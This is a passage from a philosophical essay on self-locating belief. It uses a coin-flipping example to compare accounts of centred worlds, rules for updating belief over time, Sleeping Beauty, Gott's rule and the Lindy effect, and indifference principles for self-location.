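The state may be 3 or higher if there have been two tails, and 4 or higher if there have been three, so the onlooker's evidence leaves open the states E<sub>2</sub> = {3, 4, 5, …}. The pair (5, E<sub>2</sub>) therefore represents both moments. Since a partition can put this pair in only one cell, no partition of pairs matches the question. The same pair also represents an onlooker who kept watching and counted exactly two tails, even though that onlooker knows how many flips there have been.

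In the earlier table of answers, each row was a separate body of evidence. For someone who has lost count, two rows belong to the same body of evidence:

| | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | State 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tails so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Three tails so far | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In an appendix to *Belief revision normalized*, Goodman and Salow describe a model in which agents' evidence need not settle who they are or what time it is. A centred world is now a triple (*s*, *t*, *a*) of a state, a time and an agent. For each centred world *w*, R(*w*) is the set of centred worlds compatible with the agent's evidence at *w*. As before, evidence is never false (*w* is always in R(*w*)) and agents know what their own evidence is (if *v* is in R(*w*), then R(*v*) = R(*w*)).

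With a single agent, we can leave out the agent and use the number of flips so far as the time. The onlooker who has lost count has the evidence

{(3, 2), (4, 2), (5, 2), …} ∪ {(4, 3), (5, 3), (6, 3), …}.

It includes both (5, 2) and (5, 3), which can now lie in different cells of the question. An onlooker who counted two tails has only the first half of this evidence. (Since a triple can come with only one body of evidence, the states also have to record whether the onlooker looks away.)

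Goodman and Salow introduced the triples for a different reason. They wanted to describe what several agents in a model believe about one another's evidence, and with several agents a single body of evidence no longer identifies a place. Goodman and Salow still define learning as a narrowing of the set of open states. If a neighbour tells the onlooker that there have been exactly two tails, the onlooker now knows their place, but the open states are still {3, 4, 5, …}, so by this definition they have learned nothing. The definition is meant for discoveries about the history and does not cover discoveries that are only about one's place in it.

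### What marks a place?

These triples closely resemble Lewis's centred worlds. Computer scientists use a similar model. Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle call a complete history of a system a "run", and a run together with a time a "point". An agent cannot tell two points apart if it is in the same internal state at both, as the onlooker is just before and just after 12:05. Meacham notes in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs* that points do not cover uncertainty about who one is, for example after someone has been duplicated, because a point does not specify an individual.

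Even an individual and a time may not be enough to pick out one's place in a world. Liao (2012), in *What Are Centered Worlds?*, gives counterexamples based on Perry's messy shopper. If a centred world is a world with a marked point in space and time, Perry could share his centred world with a conscious ghost who occupies the same point but is not making a mess. Perry's belief that he is making a mess should be true of him and false of the ghost. Marking a person and a time separates Perry from the ghost, but not from an older Perry who has travelled back in time and is standing elsewhere in the shop. Even if we mark a person, a point in space and a time, the ghost might travel back in time and overlap with its younger self, so that both have the same centred world.

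Liao generalises this into a recipe for any account that marks places with a list of features. The recipe is to find a feature the list omits, then describe two individuals who share every listed feature but differ in that one.

Personal time, which follows a traveller's own ageing and memories, might distinguish the two Perrys. But it depends on changes in a person's life, so it cannot distinguish between moments in the life of someone who exists forever in an otherwise empty world and always feels the same pain.

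Liao offers two remedies. The first is to list every feature an individual could have. The second is to treat the choice of a centre as basic, so that coordinates are only a rough guide to which individual we mean. Liao argues that Lewis himself held the second view. Lewis suggested marking an individual instead of a point because two cats might occupy one place. The first remedy cannot separate perfect duplicates in a symmetrical world unless being a particular individual counts as a feature, and the second leaves centres somewhat mysterious.

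For the coin, marking a time is enough, because the number of flips to come depends only on the history and the time. The answer to "How many more flips will I *see*?" can also depend on where one is at that time. Suppose an onlooker watches all five flips, travels back in time and watches them again from the next seat. After the second flip, the older self will see three more. The younger self will see those three and, after the journey, all five again, for a total of eight.

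### Probabilities for places

The triples show which answers the onlooker's evidence leaves open, but not how probable those answers are. If someone has counted the tails, their evidence includes only one place in each history, so each answer gets its probability from a single state. The evidence of the onlooker who has lost count includes two places in the five-flip history, and a prior on states does not determine how to divide the probability of state 5 between those places.

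Suppose the open states keep the probabilities they have given E<sub>2</sub>, which are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. From state 4 onwards, let λ be the share of each state's probability that goes to the place after two tails. "Three more" is true after two tails in state 5 and after three tails in state 6, so its probability is

λ × 1/8 + (1 − λ) × 1/16.

This can be anything from 1/16 to 1/8, and it affects what the onlooker should believe. With a threshold of 99 per cent, they should believe that there will be at most six more flips if λ is .28 or less, and at most seven if it is greater.

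If the probabilities are divided in this way, "one more" has probability 1/2 + (1 − λ)/4, because it is true in state 3 and after three tails in state 4. If λ is one half, this is 5/8. Oddly, the onlooker would then think that the next flip of a fair coin will probably land heads, only because they have lost count.

To avoid this, we can give every place the full prior probability of its history and then scale the results so that they sum to 1. State 3 has one open place and every later state has two. The total before scaling is

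(1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + …) + (1/16 + 1/32 + …) = 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

"Three more" then has a probability of (1/32 + 1/64) ÷ 3/8 = 1/8, and "one more" has a probability of 1/2, as they should for a fair coin. But the probability of the three-flip history falls from 1/2 to (1/8) ÷ (3/8) = 1/3. If the neighbour now says that there have been exactly two tails, that probability returns to 1/2, although the set of open states has not changed.

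Neither method follows from the chances of the histories. Goodman and Salow suggest that the prior may have to cover centred worlds as well as states, and may have to differ between agents, but they do not say how to choose it.

For most real cases of losing count, though, there is an argument for the second method. Suppose only one moment in each history matches exactly what the onlooker is experiencing now. We can add to each state whether this moment falls before or after the third flip. If the two were equally likely in advance, the bell's silence makes "before" more likely, because silence is certain before the flip but has only an even chance after it. "Before" therefore has probability 2/3 and "after" 1/3. The three-flip history then has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as it does under the second method.

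Meacham makes a similar point about wondering what time it is. When he last looked, the clock showed six, and it might now be 7:00 or 7:05. How long ago he looked is a fact about the world, so learning that it is seven rules out some worlds. He thinks it very unlikely that any two noticeably different moments of his life are indistinguishable from the inside. If he is right, pairs with detailed enough states could represent most people who lose count, and triples would be needed only when the same experience occurs twice in one history. Philosophers disagree about whether the second method is right in those cases too, most famously in the puzzle of Sleeping Beauty.

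### From "three more" to "two more"

Time causes a further problem, even for an onlooker who keeps count. The standard rule for changing probabilities, conditioning, discards the possibilities that new evidence rules out and scales up the rest in proportion. Lewis remarked in 1979 that very little happens to decision theory if we replace worlds with centred worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the replacement takes a little more work than that, as Lewis acknowledged in a 1996 footnote.

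After a third tail, a careful onlooker should leave open only new centred worlds, such as (5, 3) in place of (5, 2). Each had probability zero before the flip, because the onlooker was certain that there had been only two flips, and conditioning cannot raise a probability from zero. Meacham credits Frank Arntzenius and Chris Hitchcock with showing the same thing for someone who watches an accurate clock change from 6:00 to 6:01. They must stop being certain that it is 6:00, although nothing they learn shows that they were wrong.

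Conditioning still works for histories. The probability of state 5 correctly rises from 1/8 to 1/4 when the third flip lands tails. Bradley (2011), in *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization*, argues that in an important range of cases, new beliefs about what time it is should not affect beliefs about the history, and he opposes new rules for cases where only time has passed. But even if he is right about the history, the onlooker's belief still has to change from "three more" to "two more".

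#### Shifting, then conditioning

Schwarz's *Changing minds in a changing world* combines conditioning with a "shifting" operation. You first move the marked place in each centred world forward to the next point at which information arrives, then condition on that information. So your new probability for A should be your old probability that A would be true at the next such point, given that your new evidence would be true there.

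For example, suppose the onlooker who lost count assigns probabilities by the second method, looks up from the book, and sees the next flip land tails:

| Place before | Probability | Place after shifting | Probability after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 1/3 | (3, 3) | 0 |
| (4, 2) | 1/6 | (4, 3) | 1/3 |
| (4, 3) | 1/6 | (4, 4) | 0 |
| (5, 2) | 1/12 | (5, 3) | 1/6 |
| (5, 3) | 1/12 | (5, 4) | 1/6 |
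| (6, 2) | 1/24 | (6, 3) | 1/12 |
| (6, 3) | 1/24 | (6, 4) | 1/12 |

The table leaves out the later states, which follow the same pattern. Before the flip, "three more" was true at (5, 2) and (6, 3), which had a total probability of 1/8. Shifting moves these to (5, 3) and (6, 4), where "two more" is true, and keeps the probability at 1/8. In (3, 3) and (4, 4) the coin has just landed heads, so seeing tails eliminates them. They had half of the total probability, so the probabilities of the remaining states double, and "two more" ends up at 1/4. The onlooker still doesn't know how many tails there have been.

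#### Using a sense of time

Spohn, in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, also shifts first and then conditions, but uses the person's sense of time to decide how far to shift. The new probability that it is now time *t*′ is the sum, over every earlier time *t* and interval *z* that add up to *t*′, of

P(it was *t*) × P(*z* has passed).

In one of his examples, someone is unsure whether the earlier day was 6 or 7 June, and whether one or two days have passed since. If all four combinations are equally likely, it is now 7 June with probability 1/4, 8 June with probability 1/2, and 9 June with probability 1/4. Shifting the date in this way does not change the probabilities of histories, which only new evidence can alter.

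Spohn applies the rule to a puzzle of Arntzenius's about a prisoner. A fair coin decides whether the prisoner will soon go free. The light in the cell stays on if the prisoner will go free and otherwise goes off just before midnight. At 11 p.m. the light is still on, and the prisoner, going by their sense of time, assigns a probability of 2/3 that it is before midnight and 1/3 that it is midnight or later. The light is certain to be on before midnight and has an even chance of being on afterwards, so the probability that it is on now is 2/3 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 5/6. Since the light is certain to be on if the prisoner will go free, seeing it on raises the probability of freedom from 1/2 to (1/2) ÷ (5/6) = 3/5.

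Schwarz, in *Belief update*, criticises rules that use your later sense of how much time has passed to decide the shift. Suppose you are about to go into a coma that you are 90 per cent confident will last a week and 10 per cent confident will last a day. You know that, either way, you will wake up feeling that only a day or two has passed, so you should ignore this feeling and stay 90 per cent confident that it was a week. But if the feeling gives a probability of 90 per cent to one day and 1 per cent to a week, a rule that shifts by the feeling assigns .9 × .01 = .009 to having slept for a week and .1 × .9 = .09 to having slept for a day. The other combinations drop out, because you would still be asleep. The rule would therefore make you about 91 per cent confident that you had slept for only a day.

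Spohn's rule treats the time that seems to have passed as independent of the earlier uncertainty about the date, and he says he can offer little justification for this. In the coma case, the time that passes depends on which history is actual, so the independence fails. This objection does not affect Schwarz's own rule, which shifts each history by the amount of time that passes in it.

#### Starting from fixed priors

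Meacham's rules start from fixed prior probabilities and, at each moment, use only the centred worlds compatible with the agent's current evidence, without shifting anything. A centred world that was ruled out earlier can therefore come back into consideration.

He compares two rules of this kind. Centred conditionalization scales the priors of all the open centred worlds together. Compartmentalized conditionalization first scales the priors of the open worlds, then divides each world's probability among its open places. Suppose worlds A and B each have two open places, and each place has a probability of 1/4. Then you learn something that eliminates one of the places in A. On the centred rule, each remaining place has a probability of 1/3, so A falls to 1/3 and B rises to 2/3. On the compartmentalized rule, A and B stay at 1/2 each, so the remaining place in A has a probability of 1/2.

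Under the centred rule, your confidence about the world could swing back and forth merely because time is passing. Suppose two worlds each have one open place, and the two places are equally probable at 6:00. At 6:01 there are two new places with their own priors, and the rule does not require these to be equal. Meacham concludes that the rule needs an additional principle linking the priors of successive places. When each world has only one open place, the compartmentalized rule avoids these swings because the priors of worlds stay the same.

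Meacham prefers the compartmentalized rule. But for an onlooker whose experience is the same before and after the third flip, that rule gives the first method of assigning probabilities. If the onlooker divides each history's probability equally between its two places, they again assign a probability of 5/8 to a fair coin landing heads on the next flip.

#### Finding something that does not change

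Michael Titelbaum's approach, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, concentrates on claims that the earlier and later selves are both certain will not change in truth value between the two times. "Five flips in total" is such a claim, but "three more flips" is not. When the third flip lands tails, a careful onlooker raises the probability of "five flips in total" from 1/8 to 1/4 by ordinary conditioning. The onlooker also knows that there have now been three flips, and so gives "two more flips" a probability of 1/4 too.

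An onlooker who has lost count needs a different claim, such as "there are exactly two flips after the first one I see on looking up". Before looking up, this is equivalent to "three more", which has probability 1/8. Once the onlooker has seen a flip land tails, it is equivalent to "two more", which has probability 1/4. The result matches Schwarz's. But the method depends on finding a description that the onlooker can use both before and after looking up, and Titelbaum has to say separately what to do when there isn't one.

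### Do earlier beliefs matter?

Schwarz's rule starts from what the agent believed a moment ago, whereas Meacham's 2008 rules start from a fixed prior and the present evidence. Meacham later called the first kind of rule "sequential" and the second "epistemic kernel", and found both promising. In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz reports that he and Meacham arrived at the same sequential rule. He has also shown that, under the usual idealisations, following it maximises the expected accuracy of one's beliefs and protects one against series of bets that guarantee a loss. But he doubts that these results have convinced anyone, because most philosophers he has spoken to think that people should simply fit their beliefs to their present evidence, and that past beliefs do not directly constrain present ones.

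Schwarz replies that if evidence is only present sensory input, you would have to give up most of your beliefs about your surroundings whenever you closed your eyes. His opponents can answer that evidence includes what you remember, so closing your eyes removes very little of it. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, also argues that rational belief need not be proportional to the evidence.

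Goodman and Salow's rule for belief belongs with his opponents' views, since it gives earlier beliefs no separate role. Extending the rule to an onlooker who has lost count therefore requires a prior over centred worlds, but no shifting. The extension also raises Meacham's problem of continuity. The probability of "two more" just after an unnoticed flip should be related to the probability of "three more" just before it, and only the choice of prior can ensure this.

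## Is one's place in history evidence about that history?

Someone who has watched a fair coin land tails ten times in a row has learned nothing about how many more flips it will take to land heads, because the waiting time is memoryless. But people often treat a long past as a sign of a long future, for instance expecting a theatre that opened a century ago to outlast one that opened last month. They may have two reasons. One is that the theatre's age, which anyone could learn from a history book, shows how robust it is. The other is that they are unlikely to be looking at the theatre at an unusual moment in its life, which is a claim about their own place in its history.

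### When the chance is unknown

Suppose the onlooker has counted the tails but doesn't know how the coin is weighted. Let *p* be its chance of landing heads, and suppose the onlooker starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of more than *m* further flips after *k* tails follows in three steps:

1. For a given *p*, the chance of *k* tails in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*k* + 1).
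2. There will be more than *m* further flips exactly when the next *m* flips all land tails. The coin then lands tails *k* + *m* times in a row, which has a probability of 1/(*k* + *m* + 1).
3. Dividing the second probability by the first gives (*k* + 1)/(*k* + *m* + 1).

The last column of this table applies Goodman and Salow's rule for belief to the question "How many more times?", with a threshold of 99 per cent:

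| Tails so far | Next flip lands tails | More than 10 further flips | The onlooker believes there will be at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | .09 | 99 more flips |
| 9 | .91 | .50 | 990 more flips |
| 99 | .99 | .91 | 9,900 more flips |

For a fair coin, every row would read .50, .001 and 7.

The second column is an instance of Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has occurred *m* times in succession will occur again with probability (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2) (Zabell 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). The flipper is certain to stop eventually, but the expected number of further flips is infinite because the probability that at least *n* flips remain shrinks too slowly as *n* grows for its sum over all *n* to be finite.

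Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, uses this model to explain why many things that have already lasted longer also tend to have longer left. The coin's chance of landing heads stays the same as the tails accumulate, but the onlooker's estimate of it falls, because each tail is evidence against the higher values of *p*. After nine tails, the average value is down to 1/11. Someone who reads years later that the first nine flips of such a coin landed tails should make the same estimate, wherever they are in history, since what both have learned is de dicto.

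How much they learn depends heavily on the prior. Suppose an onlooker is 99 per cent sure that the coin is fair and spreads the other 1 per cent evenly over all values of *p*. Ten tails have a probability of 1/1,024 if the coin is fair and 1/11 under the even spread. After seeing them, the onlooker is only about 52 per cent sure that the coin is fair, and gives another tail a probability of about 70 per cent. Ord notes that the effect also fades in the long run if *p* is certain to exceed some fixed value. People do not become more likely to live another fifty years as they age, because their risk of dying rises exponentially in later life.

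### Sleeping Beauty

In that case the onlooker knew how many flips there had been. The best-known puzzle about someone who doesn't know their place in history is Sleeping Beauty, which *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) brought to wide attention. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

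Beauty might be in any of three centred worlds: heads on Monday, tails on Monday or tails on Tuesday. She might wonder whether she will be woken again. This is a de se question, since in the tails history the answer is yes on Monday and no on Tuesday. Like the onlooker who has lost count, Beauty has the same evidence on both days.

Here is what the three main views recommend:

| View | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, once she learns it is Monday |
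|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga ("thirder") | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis ("halfer") | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double-halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Another waking is still to come exactly when the coin landed tails and today is Monday. The probability of that is 1/3 on Elga's view and 1/4 on the other two.

#### One third

Elga argues in three steps:

1. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails. The two tails wakings feel exactly alike, and the same propositions about the world are true at both. So she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, which means that the two tails wakings have equal probabilities.
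2. The researchers wake Beauty on Monday whatever happens, so they could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. If she learned that it was Monday, she would be thinking about a fair coin that nobody had yet tossed, and should give heads a probability of 1/2. So heads on Monday and tails on Monday also have equal probabilities.
3. All three probabilities are therefore equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3.

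The difficulty is that Beauty was 50 per cent confident of heads before she fell asleep, and she knew then that she would wake up, so her waking rules out no possible world. Elga concedes that her change in confidence violates the Reflection Principle, which says that people who are certain they will have a particular degree of confidence tomorrow, without learning or forgetting anything in between, should have it today. He explains the change by saying that Beauty's position in time has become relevant to whether the coin landed heads. On waking she gives heads a probability of 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and her overall confidence is a weighted average of the two.

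In a 2026 draft, *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues describe a model in which Beauty learns something when she wakes. Each world can also have a "null" place, which stands for the possibility that this world is actual and you are nowhere in it. Suppose heads on Monday, heads and nowhere, tails on Monday, and tails on Tuesday each start with a probability of 1/4, so that heads and tails are equally likely. When Beauty wakes, she rules out being nowhere, and three equally likely possibilities remain.

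On this model, your existence favours worlds with more places for you to occupy. Barlow (2024), in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*, sees this as the thirders' most serious problem. With some plausible extensions, their method seems to make it certain, without any measurement, that the universe is infinite.

#### One half, then two thirds

David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001 that only new and relevant evidence should change Beauty's confidence in heads, and that waking up gives her none, so she should stay at 1/2. He agreed with Elga that the two tails wakings are equally likely, which gives each 1/4. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out tails on Tuesday, and the probability of heads rises to (1/2) ÷ (3/4), or 2/3.

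But the researchers may not have tossed the coin yet. Lewis's Beauty would then have credence 2/3 that a fair coin to be tossed that night will land heads. Conitzer (2015) points out in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* that she also violates Reflection. If the researchers always tell her on Monday what day it is, she knows beforehand that she will move to 2/3. Conitzer argues that this violation is worse than the one in Elga's view, because this Beauty knows what day it is when she reaches 2/3.

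Dogramaci and colleagues show that the problem can arise even before the experiment. If we divide each world's probability equally among its places and count Sunday as one of them, the heads world has two places with probability 1/4 each, and the tails world has three with 1/6 each. On Sunday, when Beauty knows what day it is and nothing unusual has happened to her, her probability of heads is (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/6), or 3/5, so she is already biased towards heads.

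#### One half throughout

Double-halfers hold that learning one's place should not affect one's beliefs about the world unless it rules out some worlds. Both heads and tails are compatible with its being Monday, so on this view Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2 when she learns the day. Her credence then matches the coin's chance of heads on Sunday, when she wakes and when she learns the day.

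The trouble is that the numbers do not fit together. The probability that it is Monday is 3/4, and given Monday, heads is supposed to have a probability of 1/2. Given Tuesday, it has a probability of 0. By the ordinary rules, the overall probability of heads would be 3/4 × 1/2, or 3/8, but double-halfers say it is 1/2. Barlow objects that they have to redefine conditional probability, and doubts that many statisticians would agree to do so. (Nick Bostrom's *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, which defends a "hybrid" of the two standard views, argues that the conflict with the usual rule for updating is only apparent.)

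Conitzer objects to the natural generalisation of the view, Meacham's rule of scaling up the probabilities of the worlds that one's evidence leaves open. Suppose the researchers toss two fair coins and wake Beauty on both days, however the coins land. They show her the result of the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell which day it is. She sees heads. How confident should she be that the two coins landed the same way?

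Beauty's confidence that the coins match should surely stay at 1/2, because seeing one fair coin does not affect the chance that the other matches it. But the rule gives 1/3 if she sees heads. Her evidence then rules out only the world with two tails, and the coins match in just one of the three remaining worlds, which were equally likely. The rule also gives 1/3 if she sees tails. So on Sunday she knows that her confidence will fall from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever she sees, and that it will return to 1/2 as soon as someone tells her the day.

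Thirders get the right answer, 1/2, by counting wakings, since Beauty sees heads in four possible wakings and the coins match in two of them. A halfer can also get it by treating the present waking as a random draw from all of Beauty's wakings in the actual world. She is then certain to see heads if both coins landed heads, and has only an even chance of seeing heads if the coins differ. But in the original puzzle, the same method gives Lewis's credence of 2/3 in heads once Beauty learns that it is Monday. This is because a random waking has only an even chance of being Monday's if the coin landed tails.

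These difficulties are connected. Dogramaci and colleagues prove that, if people update in the usual way and every place has some probability, no prior can meet all three of these conditions: it gives a fair coin an even chance overall, it gives the coin an even chance given that the toss is still to come, and it treats "I have this evidence" as no more informative about the world than "someone has this evidence". Anyone who keeps both conditions about the coin must therefore allow that one's own place is evidence about the world in a way that a stranger's is not.

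### "How many more?" and "How many in total?"

Flipping for Heads becomes a longer version of Sleeping Beauty if the onlooker sleeps between flips and forgets every waking. Suppose they wake just before each flip, so that a history with *n* flips contains *n* wakings. As with the onlooker who had lost count, thirders give each waking the full chance of its history and then scale the results to sum to 1, so each of the *n* wakings has a probability of 1/2<sup>*n*+1</sup>. Halfers divide the history's chance equally among its wakings, which gives each a probability of 1/(*n* × 2<sup>*n*</sup>).

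| Question and view | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips in total, thirder | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| Flips in total, halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Flips still to come, thirder | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Flips still to come, halfer | .69 | .19 | .07 |

So the thirder's answers to "How many more times?" match those of an onlooker who has kept count, while the halfer's answers to "How many times in total?" match the chances before the first flip. Someone who has lost count cannot give both sets of answers. The disagreement about Beauty is in effect about which question should keep its original probabilities when one loses track of one's place.

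Now suppose someone tells the onlooker that the coin has not been flipped yet. Thirders and double-halfers then give heads on the first flip a probability of 1/2, while Lewis's view gives it about .72. Double-halfers lower their probability that the next flip lands heads from .69 to 1/2 no matter how many earlier flips they learn of, so they can foresee the drop before they ask. Thirders' beliefs about the next flip always match its chance, which seems a considerable advantage for a question about the future. But on their view, waking up halves the probability that there is only one flip in total, merely because longer histories contain more wakings.

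### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a general rule about the future by treating his place in a history as a random draw. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000) quotes his account to a journalist of visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was an even chance that he was in the middle half of the Wall's history. In that case, its future would be between one third and three times as long as its past, or between 2⅔ and 24 years. The Wall came down 20 years later, within that range.

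In general, let the fraction of the total duration that has already passed be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The future is at least *Y* times as long as the past exactly when this fraction is at most 1/(1 + *Y*). So the probability that the future is at least *Y* times as long as the past is

1/(1 + *Y*).

There is then a 95 per cent probability that the future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. Gott applied this to our species, which he took to be 200,000 years old, and predicted that it would last between about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years longer.

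The formula is the same as the one for the coin of unknown weight, except that *k* + 1 takes the place of the past duration. If we put *m* = *Y*(*k* + 1) into (*k* + 1)/(*k* + *m* + 1), we get 1/(1 + *Y*). *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2022) likewise finds one of Gott's conclusions mathematically equivalent to Laplace's rule, although it rejects his arguments. So one can reach Gott's numbers from a uniform prior over an unknown constant chance, without any assumption about one's own place.

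#### Does the random draw do any work?

Caves argues that one's place in history only rules out histories too short to include it. If you know that something is under way but not how old it is, Gott's rule holds whatever its likely duration, but it only tells you that half of all such things are in the first half of their lives. Once you know the age, you should rule out shorter durations and keep the relative probabilities of the rest, so the result depends entirely on your prior over durations.

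In his examples, that prior is obvious. Suppose an atom with an average life of 20 minutes has lasted 15. Gott's rule gives it a 20 per cent chance of lasting another hour, but its actual chance is e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5 per cent. The rule would also give a stranger celebrating her fiftieth birthday an even chance of living past 100, and one chance in three of living past 150.

In 1999 Caves offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six dogs over ten years old owned by people in Caves's department. Caves bet that each dog would die before reaching twice its age, and gave Gott two-to-one odds. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list of the department's dogs. Caves reported in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that all six dogs had died.

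Gott's own evidence has the same limitation. Gott reports in *Space Longevity* that the 95 per cent version of the rule has succeeded for 94.55 per cent of the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, with one case still open. But this sample includes leaders at every stage of their time in office, and Caves agrees that the rule works for samples of that kind. The result doesn't show that a leader who took office yesterday has an even chance of leaving by tomorrow.

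Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, think that Caves reads Gott uharitably, because Gott says that other information about how long something will last should override his rule. They defend the rule for cases of real ignorance. A visitor to a park who knows nothing about geysers might find one that has been erupting for minutes and another that has been erupting for years. It would be much more surprising if the older one stopped just then. The philosopher Elliott Sober would say that the visitor should make no prediction without data on geysers, but Monton and Kierland think this position is hard to maintain in practice.

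But what the visitor should conclude depends on how they came to be there. Suppose that, with equal probability, either all geysers erupt for one hour or all erupt for a thousand hours, and the visitor finds a geyser in the first hour of its eruption. If a guide picked it at random from the geysers that were erupting, this is strong evidence for short eruptions, because the visitor was certain to see a first hour if eruptions last one hour, but had only a one in a thousand chance if they last a thousand. If the visitor came across a single geyser at a random time, and could have found it dormant, they learn nothing about the duration, because the chance of arriving in the first hour of an eruption is the same however long it goes on afterwards.

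Caves has the second kind of visit in mind. Long eruptions are easier to stumble on, so finding the geyser active favours long durations. Finding it young favours short ones to the same degree, so the two effects cancel. Gott's defence of his rule leaves out the first effect, so he needs a different prior to reach the same formula. If *T* is the total duration, Gott needs a prior proportional to 1/*T*, while Caves needs one proportional to 1/*T*<sup>2</sup>. Both priors express ignorance of the time scale, though in different ways. In either case, once the visitor knows the age, the prior determines the prediction.

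Sleeping Beauty has the same structure, and heads gives the short history. Elga's Beauty is like the visitor who stumbles on a geyser. Her waking is evidence for the longer history, and learning that it is Monday exactly cancels that evidence. Lewis's Beauty is like the visitor with the guide. She treats Monday as a random draw from wakings that were bound to occur, so she concludes that the history is probably short. The Doomsday argument of Brandon Carter and John Leslie applies similar reasoning to humanity. Monton and Kierland note that it raises the probability of an early end whatever one's prior. However, a guide actually makes a selection, whereas nobody selected which of her wakings Beauty is having.

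### Are the places in one history equally likely?

Elga and Lewis both treat the two tails wakings as equally likely, and Gott treats all the moments in a history as equally likely. Recent work disputes this assumption.

Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about one's place. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, your uncertainty is only superficially about your place, because in each possible world you wake at one particular time, and the biology of sleep makes some times likelier than others. But suppose, as in another of Elga's examples, that someone has made a perfect duplicate of Dr Evil, and you don't know whether you are the original or the copy. Both exist in the same world, and no physical process put you in one body instead of the other. Adlam calls this uncertainty "pure" and argues that rationality doesn't require any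 particular probabilities here.

Part of the argument uses Bertrand's paradox, in which treating possibilities as equally likely gives different results depending on how one divides them up. Suppose Beauty's Monday waking lasts one hour and her Tuesday waking lasts two. Given tails, Monday has a probability of 1/2 if she treats wakings as equally likely, but 1/3 if she treats hours as equally likely. Elga might reply that he relies on a much narrower principle, which applies only when two situations are indistinguishable to the person in them. But each of Beauty's wakings contains many moments, and it isn't obvious which of them the principle should count.

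Adlam also argues that the probabilities people assign in such cases merely encode their practical goals when they bet, and that the double-halfer position follows. Beauty then gives heads a probability of 1/2, but she could reasonably give another waking any probability from 0 to 1/2. An onlooker whose experience really was identical before and after an unnoticed flip would have the same freedom about how many flips remain. Conitzer's two-coin example is a problem for anyone who extends the view in the natural way.

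David Builes takes a middle position in a 2024 paper that Dogramaci and colleagues discuss. He requires indifference only between places that exist at the same time. This requirement would apply to Dr Evil and his duplicate, but not to Monday and Tuesday, so it would leave Elga's first step without support.

Dogramaci and colleagues examine a stronger principle than Elga's. It gives any two places in the same world the same prior probability, even if the people there have different evidence. They worry that this leads to scepticism. Some cosmological theories imply that the universe contains vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance and exist for a moment with random experiences. If most of those who share your evidence are Boltzmann brains, then under this principle you have to either reject the cosmology, however good the evidence for it, or believe that you too are hallucinating.

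Two members of the group, Sinan Dogramaci and Miriam Schoenfield, argued in 2025 that indifference has absurd consequences, but they have since accepted that two of their arguments rest on questionable assumptions. The new draft explores an alternative, bias, which gives places where one is massively deceived a lower prior probability than other places in the same world. Bias is attractive partly because many replies to scepticism justify trusting oneself but not everyone else. For example, to inquire at all, you may have to trust your own senses but not a stranger's.

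Bias faces an objection that Elga's view doesn't, because it violates Reflection even without memory loss. Suppose you are sitting with your eyes closed in a room whose walls will look red when you open them, and there is an even chance that the walls are white and lit by trick red lighting. With your eyes closed, you are not deceived in either case. If places where you are deceived get a tenth of the usual weight, the probability of trick lighting drops from 1/2 to 1/11 when you open your eyes. You knew all along that the walls would look red, so you could make yourself confident that the lighting is normal just by deciding to look.

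One remedy is to discount a person's whole life if they are ever deceived, so that the discount already applies while their eyes are closed. But then someone who knows the chance of a future event may have to assign it a different probability. Suppose Harry and Sally are about to open their eyes. A fair coin will decide whether they die first or survive, and if they survive, Harry will hallucinate. The remedy discounts Harry in the world where they survive, so both should think that world less than 50% likely.

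It is also hard to say who counts as deceived. Someone who knowingly switches on a red light and sees a white wall as red is not deceived in the relevant sense, since they correctly believe that the wall is white. Defining people as deceived when the beliefs that would be rational for them are inaccurate would be circular, because the theory is supposed to tell us which beliefs are rational. Dogramaci and colleagues offer no general alternative.

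## What should one do when the best act depends on one's place?

Suppose an onlooker who has counted three tails can buy either of two tickets. The "further" ticket pays $1 for each flip still to come, and the "total" ticket pays $1 for each flip in the whole experiment, including the three already made.

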